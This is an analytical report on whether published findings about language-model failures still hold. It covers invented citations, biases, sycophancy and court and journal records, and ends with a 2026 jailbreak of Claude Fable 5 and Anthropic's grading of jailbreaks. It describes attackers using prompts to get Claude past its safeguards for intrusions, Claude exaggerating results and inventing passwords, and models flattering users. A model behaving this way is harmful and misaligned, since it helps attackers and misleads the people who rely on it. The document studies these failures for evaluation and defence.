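One of the 50 findings comes from a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. If the trend line for this finding had ended at 22%, e, the fraction of the effect that remains, would be 0.4. Queen and Zou call a finding expired when e is 0.2 or less, which here means a rate of 11% or less, and they sort the rest by e.

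| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Fake citations, miscounted letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 | Hallucination in niche domains, invented software packages, social biases, jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

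The findings that no longer hold are mostly mistakes on tasks with a right answer, and more capable models should make fewer of these. Most of the findings that persisted or grew are preferences, and there is no similar reason to expect those to disappear as capability increases.

### Invented references and obscure facts

Queen and Zou sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invent citations, although some models still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, Turner (2026) describes the newest models' rate of invented citations as at or near zero. This improvement is much larger than the "expired" label requires.

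This fits the statistical theory of hallucination quite well. Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't imply that models must invent references, so better models should be able to stop. The theorem does apply to facts that the training text rarely mentions. Such facts are common in niche domains, where hallucination has decreased but not disappeared.

Newer models also still invent package names, though less often. Programmers build software from ready-made packages, and a model writing code sometimes names one that doesn't exist. Even a low rate can matter, because while the installation may simply fail, an attacker may also have noticed the invented name and published malicious code under it.

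Walters and Wilder's result covers only the crudest kind of false citation, in which the cited work doesn't exist. A model can pass this check by citing a real article for a claim the article doesn't contain, an error that remained common on HalluHard even with web search. A model could also lower its rate of made-up citations by citing only famous works, but its literature reviews would be poor.

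Invented references kept appearing in papers after some models stopped producing them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 of them.

### Social biases and old jailbreaks

Like niche hallucinations, most of the social biases in the re-test are weaker but still present. "Weakened" is a broad label that can cover both a bias that has lost most of its strength and one that retains well over a fifth of it. Earlier models also left more questions unanswered in Arabic than in English, but that gap has largely closed.

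A stereotype about Black women lasted much longer than most of the effects that disappeared. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"; Gubailovsky, 2026) reports that models kept describing Black women as "resilient" for more than three years after researchers first reported it. Perhaps the stereotype lasted because "resilient" sounds like a compliment. Developers train models not to insult people, and a rater checking for insults would see nothing wrong with the word. It is still a stereotype if the model uses it much more often for Black women than for others in the same situation.

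Newer models are also less susceptible to jailbreaks and prompt injection. But the re-test used attacks that researchers had already published, which developers have had time to train against, so it can't show how well a new method would work. The result is therefore compatible with AISI's finding that experts can still break every system they test, though it takes them longer on the best-defended ones.

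### Preferences that grew stronger

One of the three strengthened findings is that a model acting as a judge prefers its own output, and this preference is now stronger than in the original study. This preference affects how researchers measure hallucinations, biases about groups of people and jailbreaks, although none of the three findings directly concerns these failures.

Models grade many of the tests described in earlier sections. A grader's preferences probably have little effect on AA-Omniscience scores, because the grader has an answer key. They could matter more when a model decides whether a long reply is harmful or which of two essays is better. Franco's use of five judges from different companies gives some protection. Developers who use one model to rate another during post-training might also pass the judge's preferences on to the new model.

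Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold for newer models. These models no longer tend to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it, which should help reduce hallucination, because a model that gives in to a mistaken user ends up stating a falsehood. But their praise now depends more on what the user prefers. A model could therefore stand by its arithmetic and still praise a bad poem because the user likes it.

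Models' preference for their own output may not extend to machine writing in general. Models originally also preferred AI-written abstracts to human-written ones, but the trend line shows that this preference has reversed.

With 50 findings and only 20 models, a few trend lines could rise by chance, so the three increases are weaker evidence than the 39 declines. Even among the ten findings about models as judges and reviewers, only three persisted or grew.

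### What an "expired" finding can hide

A trend line describes the whole panel, so a finding can expire while the effect stays strong in some models, as Queen and Zou point out. Suppose 18 of the 20 models invent 2% of their citations and the other two invent 50%, with no trend over time. The line would be flat at 6.8%, giving an e of 0.12, and the finding would count as expired. But a student using one of the two bad models would get nearly as many fake references as ChatGPT's users did in 2023.

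The scale also counts a finding as expired when the effect reverses. In the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a racial gap of 2.1 points in favour of White candidates, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had one of 1.0 point in favour of Black candidates. Dividing the second gap by the first, with the second counted as negative, gives an e of about −0.5, well below 0.2. The original finding no longer holds, but the newer model still treats identical applicants differently.

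Famous tests raise another difficulty, because models may have learned the answers. Counting the r's in "strawberry" became a standing joke about chatbots, and many web pages now give the answer as three. Recent models have also memorized a lot of published research. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of papers that a conference had already judged, and it named the true first author in all 27 cases where it offered a name. The researchers avoided this problem in their main experiment, on AI reviewers, by using submissions that were still awaiting a decision.

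Newer models may have seen the original test questions in training. A re-test can't easily avoid this problem, because changing the questions would spoil the comparison with the original result. But the tester can run new questions alongside the old ones. A model that counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly but fails on an unfamiliar word has probably memorized the answer without learning to count letters.

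A model may pass a test that was not in its training data and still have the underlying weakness. Sun and colleagues found an example in Llama 3, although they compared a base model with its assistant version rather than an old model with a new one. On their direct questions about race, the assistant's rate of biased answers gives an e of 0.16, so the bias would count as expired. On their indirect test, the excess over chance gives an e of 2.9, a large increase, though some of it may come from the meaning of "black" as a colour. A researcher who re-ran only the direct test would conclude that post-training had nearly solved the problem.

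Queen and Zou's choice of findings probably makes the declines look larger than they would for failures in general. Researchers tend to publish and cite striking results. Some of those results will have been striking partly by luck, and repeating them would show a smaller effect even if the models had not changed. Developers also try to fix well-known failures because they are embarrassing. Obscure or undiscovered weaknesses don't get that attention, so it would be wrong to assume that 44% of them have expired too.

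The re-test also compares models by release date rather than by capability. The results are therefore good evidence that most of these failures have lessened, but weaker evidence that greater capability reduced them.

### How long a finding lasts

Gubailovsky reports that nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, after about 16 months on average. Some disappeared much sooner. For example, models stopped reasoning at length about simple arithmetic roughly six weeks after researchers described the problem.

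The 16-month average understates how long a typical finding lasts. It leaves out the 28 findings that haven't expired, and including them would raise it. It is also skewed towards short-lived findings, because a weakness first described in late 2025 counts only if it disappeared within a year. The share of findings that survive to a given age is a fairer measure, and Gubailovsky puts it at about 60% after two years.

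Queen and Zou report that within 15 months of publication, most of the findings either no longer held or had much smaller effects. This is consistent with the 60%, because they count weakened findings as well as expired ones. Two years after a paper is published, the failure it describes probably still occurs, but the percentage it gives is probably too high.

The dates when effects disappeared are estimates. Some of the original findings date from late 2022, but the oldest model in the panel came out in July 2024. If an effect vanished between those dates, the panel can show only that it was gone by July 2024.

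### The same name with a different bias

Queen and Zou compare different models. A single product can also change while its name stays the same, as Facchini (2026) found in *Auditing a Moving Target* by repeating an audit. A language model plays a venture capital investor. It reads a startup's pitch and a profile of the founder, then decides whether to invest and how much. Within each study the pitch stays the same, while the founder's name and university vary to signal gender, origin and an elite education. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and five weeks after that, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers.

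A year after the first round, Facchini could still reach only one of its four models under its old name. The providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the service Facchini used. The remaining model still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but this premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its former size, an e of 0.8 on Queen and Zou's scale. A customer would have noticed no new release during that year.

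Facchini uses "version drift" to describe a provider changing how a supposedly unchanged model runs, such as by altering its safety filters or default settings. "Product drift" means the model itself is replaced or removed. Only one model was available for the study's year-long comparison, so the study can't show how common version drift is or how large it usually gets.

The successors to the other models showed the same preference in different forms. Elite graduates came out ahead in all 16 combinations of model and date, but the size of their advantage varied. In one successor, the preference affected whether a founder was funded but not the amount, so an auditor who looked only at how much funded founders received could have missed it. The industry made little difference. When Facchini gave six models six pitches from different industries, the advantage appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations,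 and all three exceptions came from the same model.

This is strong evidence that a preference can persist from older models to newer ones. But the preference may not be a bias in the sense used here, because an investor might reasonably treat a degree from a selective university, unlike a founder's race or gender, as some evidence of ability. The result is therefore a poor guide to whether racial or gender bias lasts as long, and the hiring experiments suggest that those biases can reverse.

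Queen and Zou use "expire" to mean that the effect behind a finding has largely gone, whereas Facchini uses it to mean that the evidence from an audit no longer applies because the audited model has changed or no longer exists, even though the bias may continue. This matters in New York City, where employers must commission an independent bias audit of their AI hiring tools, and the result remains valid for up to a year. The providers that Facchini examined promise between zero and six months' notice before they change or retire a model. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider missed its own deadline.

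Facchini wants a change of model to trigger a new audit, and wants providers to state the exact version in every response. Employers would then at least know when their evidence was out of date. Now, an employer can pass an audit in January and by summer be relying on an unaudited model with the same product name.

### How old the published evidence is

Much of the research that people cite about current AI tested models that were already old by the time it was published. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 comparative studies of language models published between 2023 and November 2026, and counted the days from the release of the newest model in each study to the study's publication. The other models tested were older still. The median gap more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell modestly in 2026.

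Gabashvili also cites an analysis of 5,343 medical publications on generative AI. The newest model each one tested was a median of 14.2 months old at publication. A year later, the models in a typical paper are more than two years old.

In Gabashvili's sample, 97% of the 2026 studies whose newest model had an identifiable successor came out after that successor's release. Gabashvili notes that this doesn't make their findings wrong. The successor may behave the same way, but a reader can't assume so without a new test.

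Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. Of the journal articles published after a successor to the tested model was released, 80.6% were already out of date when the journal received the manuscript. Preprints used models that were on average 109 days newer than those in journal submissions, after adjustment for the year and for how Gabashvili had found the study. Many of the studies come from medicine, so the figures may not apply to every field.

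Turner gives an example of how such a delay misleads readers. In April 2026, *PLOS One* published a study in which doctoral students did better than "generative AI" on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions in the life sciences. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers acknowledge this in their discussion, and Turner does not object to their design. But a reader who saw only the main claim would think it was about the AI of 2026.

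Often nobody can repeat an old experiment exactly, because the model it used is no longer available. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) traced the models used in 74,029 papers on language technology. Among papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% on at least one that the provider had already shut down. For 1,348 of these papers, the providers had shut down every such model the paper used.

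Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. The rest used a broader name such as "GPT-4", which covers several releases that may behave differently. If the original model is no longer available, a researcher who gets a lower error rate from its successor can compare it only with the published figure. Changes in prompts, settings or grading may account for some of the difference, and the researcher can't rerun the old model to check.

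## Court filings, lawsuits and other records from real use

Court rulings, journal retractions, lawsuits and developers' reports of misuse record what happened when people relied on a model, or attacked one, outside a test. They show that these failures happen in real use and cause harm. They are poor evidence about error rates, though, because the number of recorded incidents also rises when more people use AI and when courts and journals look harder. In many cases nobody knows which model was involved, and when the model is known, it is often an old one.

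### Counting invented cases in court

The best-known record is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in law. It lists decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually an invented citation. An accusation by the other side isn't enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and calls this a judgement call.

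The counts below come from Charlotin's page and from four sources that quoted it on other dates: eDiscovery Today (2025), Social Science Space, the legal software company Vaquill AI, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | 149 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 719 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
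| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 cases in the United States at the start of June 2026. A legal trade site, using the same database, put the American total at 1,598 by that month, up from about 200 a year earlier. The 1,598 is almost certainly the worldwide total, since the American total had reached only 1,492 even in October.

A running total like this can hardly fall, so the number of new cases is more informative. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The last figure will probably rise. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 fourth-quarter cases, so at least 33 of the additions must have been older decisions that Charlotin had just found. Still, the 19% fall between the first and third quarters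 is substantial. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools.

He also doubts that the problem was ever very big. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* makes a similar point by comparing an earlier American count, 955, with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since January 2023, which works out to about one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But most of those 40 million cases may have involved no AI, so the ratio is a poor measure of the risk in a chatbot-written brief. It also leaves out every invented citation that nobody caught, as Clio warns.

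### The Avianca filing

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York, made invented citations famous. The airline asked the court to dismiss the claim. The plaintiff's lawyers, whose research subscription gave them little access to federal decisions, asked ChatGPT for precedents and put the answers in their brief.

At least six of the decisions did not exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a ruling by a federal appeals court. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the rulings. ChatGPT had written these copies too, and the copies cited other cases that didn't exist.

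In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's entry, he punished them less for the original mistake than for failing to check it and then standing by it.

The judge attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an exhibit. Lawyers use Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, to check whether cases are real. According to UNC Law Library, both loaded the fake opinion's text along with the ruling and turned its citations into links. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with a picture of it.

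People still cite cases invented by AI in court, despite three years of publicity. In the United States, about 60% of the incidents involve people representing themselves and 40% involve lawyers. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April. After being told that he had cited a made-up precedent, he promised that it wouldn't happen again, then cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor was in trouble in November for relying on an imaginary case, which reportedly came from an AI answer in an ordinary web search. Someone who uses a search engine may not realise that a language model wrote the answer.

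### Why cases can rise while errors fall

In the repeated tests described earlier, the newest models had almost stopped inventing references. The court count nevertheless grew about tenfold in the year to May 2026. Both can be true, because

recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share filed with an invented citation × share that a court catches

Suppose people draft 10,000 filings with AI in one year, and 2% of them reach the court citing an invented case. That makes 200 bad filings. The next year the error rate halves to 1%, but people draft 100,000 filings, so the number of bad ones rises to 1,000. If courts also go from catching one in ten bad filings to catching one in five, the number recorded rises tenfold, from 20 to 200, even though each filing is half as likely to be bad.

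These numbers are invented, and the real size of each factor is much harder to determine. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey of law students working in firms for the summer. The share using AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year, which is far less than a tenfold increase. Each student may be using it far more than before, though, and use may have grown faster among people without lawyers, who account for most of the cases. Courts have certainly become more alert. AI may also be increasing the total number of filings, though Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* cautions that this is difficult to prove.

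The error rate for legal citations has not fallen steadily either. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, on 92 requests for legal documents. Each model had been the default for free users, so people without a lawyer might well have used them. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

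The later models had a harder task, partly because they cited more cases per document and more obscure ones. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark rulings, which other courts had typically cited more than 500 times. The rulings cited by one version of GPT-4o had typically been cited 105 times. Someone has to check every citation, and obscure ones take the longest.

Liu and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that the problem was not correcting itself. Later quarterly figures suggest that it may have begun to, at least for citations to cases that don't exist at all. The newest model in their study, GPT-5.1, dates from late 2025 and has since been replaced by several generations of models.

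Court records lag even further behind the models. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the court ruled in November 2026 on a brief that a lawyer had revised with AI by January. A ruling is therefore better evidence about the previous year's models than about current ones. Most of the 719 entries in the database in December 2025 also did not identify the model.

The same Delaware case shows that errors can remain even when invented citations are gone. The other side found fabricated quotations and invented legal rules in the brief (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). The lawyer admitted using AI without checking its citations and filed a corrected version the next day, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already observed in February that the problem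 now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Such errors are harder to notice than an invented case, so a shift towards them could explain part of the fall in recorded cases.

### Invented references in papers

Scientific papers are better than court filings for measuring hallucination, because researchers can check nearly all the references instead of relying on judges to flag false ones. Yin's team, whose estimate for 2025 appeared earlier, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large catalogues of published work. Even before chatbots existed, some references matched nothing because of typing errors or gaps in the catalogues, so the team measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its earlier level and attributed the excess to language models.

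By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central's journal articles, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN (working papers in social science and law). It rose most steeply from mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. The estimate for the whole year assumes that the trend up to August continued.

The team found that most of the affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones, so the numbers did not come from just a handful of careless authors. This pattern is what one would expect from authors who accept a chatbot's suggestions and check only some of them. Peer review removed few of the invented references. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of them were still in the published article.

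Another audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in *The Lancet*, counted affected papers instead of references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references* (2026) reports that the audit found one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The two audits found the same trend but different levels. In every collection that Yin's team examined, the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by 2 percentage points or more, several times the *Lancet* figure. The *Lancet* audit probably missed many fabrications because it skipped references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented reference may well lack. *Practical Neurology* points out that the audit never estimated how many it had missed. The audit also couldn't establish whether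 the cause was AI or old-fashioned misconduct. Yin's method could overcount, because it would count anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 as hallucination.

Neither audit provides much evidence about the models of late 2026. A paper published in January 2026 took months to write and review, so any AI-generated references in it came from models of 2025 or earlier. If the newest models have stopped inventing references, the rate of fake references in journals should start falling in 2027.

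The Chinese news site ifeng reports that in July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain that contained invented references, nine months after publishing it. Its authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers for real papers and asked it to turn them into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references it returned could not be found in any public database. A simple database lookup would have produced the correct references, so missing information was not the problem. The authors used a text generator instead and didn't check its output against their original list.

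### A consultancy report with a refund

Consulting clients have also received invented sources. In 2025 the Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

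Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025 and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It disclosed in the new version that its team had used GPT-4o, which was by then more than a year old. The department that had commissioned the review said the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but a reader of the original could not have known which parts rested on real sources. The errors came to light because an outside expert knew the field well enough to recognise that one of the cited books did not exist, and a report on a subject of less interest might never have had such a reader.

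### Error rates in ordinary conversations

Developers can see what people really ask, so they could publish much better figures than anyone outside, but they seldom do. OpenAI published some in August 2025 in the GPT-5 system card, a document released with the model. It gave its models web search and ran them on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A second model, also with web search, then checked the answers for factual errors.

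| Model | Answers with at least one major factual error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 11.6% |
| o3 | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 4.8% |

GPT-5's results on AA-Omniscience imply that it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, ten times the 4.8%. But it had no web search on that test, and ordinary questions are easier. The two figures also count different things, since a long answer may contain dozens of claims and a benchmark answer only one. A test built to be hard is useful for comparing models, but its error rate doesn't measure the chance that a chatbot's next answer is false.

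Even the lower figure, one answer in 21 with a major error, isn't small for a product that gives an enormous number of answers every day. OpenAI designed the measurement, ran it and chose to publish it, and the model it tested has since been replaced several times.

### Lawsuits over automated hiring

Bias is much less documented than hallucination, because a judge can look up an invented case, but a rejected applicant sees only one rejection and can't know whether another name would have changed the outcome. The number of lawsuits is therefore an even worse guide to bias than the court database is to hallucination, and it probably understates the problem.

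The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley brought in a federal court in California in 2023. Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

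The court's main rulings have dealt with whether the case may proceed and for whom. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue disparate impact, meaning that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated some of the work of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40, though the court can reverse that decision once it has more evidence. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject some 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

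Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. If the case reaches that question, the evidence will probably be a comparison of rejection rates between groups, which is closer to the group standard of fairness than to a paired audit. That evidence may also have little bearing on advanced AI, because Mobley's applications go back to 2017, years before employers could have used anything like a modern chatbot to read them.

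In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, another seller of hiring software. They allege that it compiled secret reports on them and scored them without giving them the chance, which the law requires for credit reports, to see the reports and correct mistakes. The complaint is about secrecy, not bias, but applicants who could see their scores would find it much easier to discover whether a group was at a disadvantage.

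### Safeguards bypassed outside tests

Attackers have got past safeguards in real operations as well as in authorised tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group had used prompts to get past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that the attackers succeeded against a small number of their targets.

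The same report says that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, as a lawyer should, so a model that hallucinates less would have been more useful to them.

One documented operation is enough to show that jailbreaks cause harm outside the laboratory, but not to show how common they are. Anthropic sees only the traffic on its own services and reports only what it detects and chooses to publish. When people run open-weight models on their own computers, no developer has a record of it. A count of banned accounts would not help much, because much misuse, such as asking for a polite email in good English to use in a scam, involves no jailbreak.

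## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

In June 2026 a US government order over a jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw its new model, Claude Fable 5, for nearly three weeks. Researchers had found the jailbreak, and Anthropic says weaker models could already do everything it unlocked. The government published very little of its case, so outsiders still can't tell how serious the jailbreak was.

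### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners using it to defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using that ability.

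Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud business, found a way past those safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government heard about their report and, on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, sent Anthropic an export control directive.

Export controls usually restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this one barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that had been sending Fable 5 a greeting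 about once a minute. The model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, a little over four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

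Customers can lose a widely used model within hours because of a bypass that nobody is known to have used in an attack. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to plan for this, perhaps with open models they can run themselves. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and told companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. OpenAI's next models, the GPT-5.6 family, went through a government-required preview before their wider release in July.

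### How serious was the bypass?

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an assessment by the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the administration as saying that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a 26 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had brought "significant progress". (The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.) Neither statement describes what the model had done. Most public detail about Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making them look minor.

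Accounts also differ on what happened before the directive. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak, and its statement mentions no earlier request to withdraw the model. The difference matters because the government's order is easier to defend if Anthropic had already refused such a request than if it had no warning.

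Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same things. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It also reported that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, these particular answers would have given an attacker nothing that other models couldn't provide.

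This is good evidence about the answers in the report but weaker evidence about the technique that produced them. A model that finds an easy flaw may or may not find a hard one under the same jailbreak. To find out, testers would need to try the technique on software with flaws that only a model like Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but doesn't describe such a test.

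Anthropic's description of the incident also changed. On 12 June it wrote of "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. It still called the episode routine defensive work. Security professionals do write such code to demonstrate a flaw, but the rules Anthropic published a few days later list exploit development among the things Fable 5 should refuse to do.

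Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying, arguing that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. Test results support this argument. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK's AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. In July, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for two of Fable 5's competitors but none for Fable 5.

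Fable 5 was therefore an odd model to single out for weak safeguards. The better argument for the government is that Fable 5's safeguards blocked access to more dangerous abilities than its competitors' did, so even a small gap in them deserved attention. That would justify an urgent investigation, but it would justify a recall only if the gap gave users access to those abilities, and the government's public statements don't show that it did.

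### The safety margin and three grades of jailbreak

Much cybersecurity work is "dual use", meaning it can help a defender or an attacker. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
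| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic has them block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests normally score at least 60. A developer with no margin would block everything from 60 upwards, so a user who disguised a harmful request well enough to lower its score from 70 to 50 would get an answer. With a 30-point margin, the developer would block everything from 30 upwards, and the same disguise would fail. It would still work for a request that normally scores 45, but that request was probably harmless anyway. However, the margin also blocks harmless requests that score between 30 and 60.

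Anthropic uses this picture to grade jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets through a request within the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, such as help with one kind of attack. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic graded every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor. On 12 June it had called the one behind the directive "narrow", but it was then only distinguishing narrow jailbreaks from universal ones.

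The grades depend on what a jailbreak unlocks, not on how ingenious the technique is. They also depend on where the developer sets the limit of its margin. Anthropic places finding well-known flaws inside the margin and writing an exploit outside it, so the Amazon case is harder to grade than the company's verdict suggests.

### The new classifier and later tests

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique.

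When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. The new classifier therefore did little to keep those answers from anyone, though it might stop someone from using the technique to access abilities that only Fable 5 has.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this drawback, so the public knows less precisely how large it is than how much the change helps. Users found the model too restrictive even before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. After its return, some complained that it also blocked basic biology questions.

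Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported on 7 August that Anthropic had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. This suggests that Anthropic considered most of the earlier biology blocks unnecessary, but it isn't evidence that false alarms in coding also fell.

One report from Amazon can't show how common jailbreaks of Fable 5 are. The larger studies by FAR.AI and Franco, described earlier, are more informative. Together they found occasional harmful answers but no universal jailbreak. This roughly matches Anthropic's prediction at launch that people would find many limited jailbreaks but that a universal one would take a great deal of resources to produce. But FAR.AI tested the model in July, after the new classifier was in place, so its result doesn't show whether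 the safeguards in place on 12 June were as strong.

### A scale for severity

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in July published an early version that scores jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker, widely available tools can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
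| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
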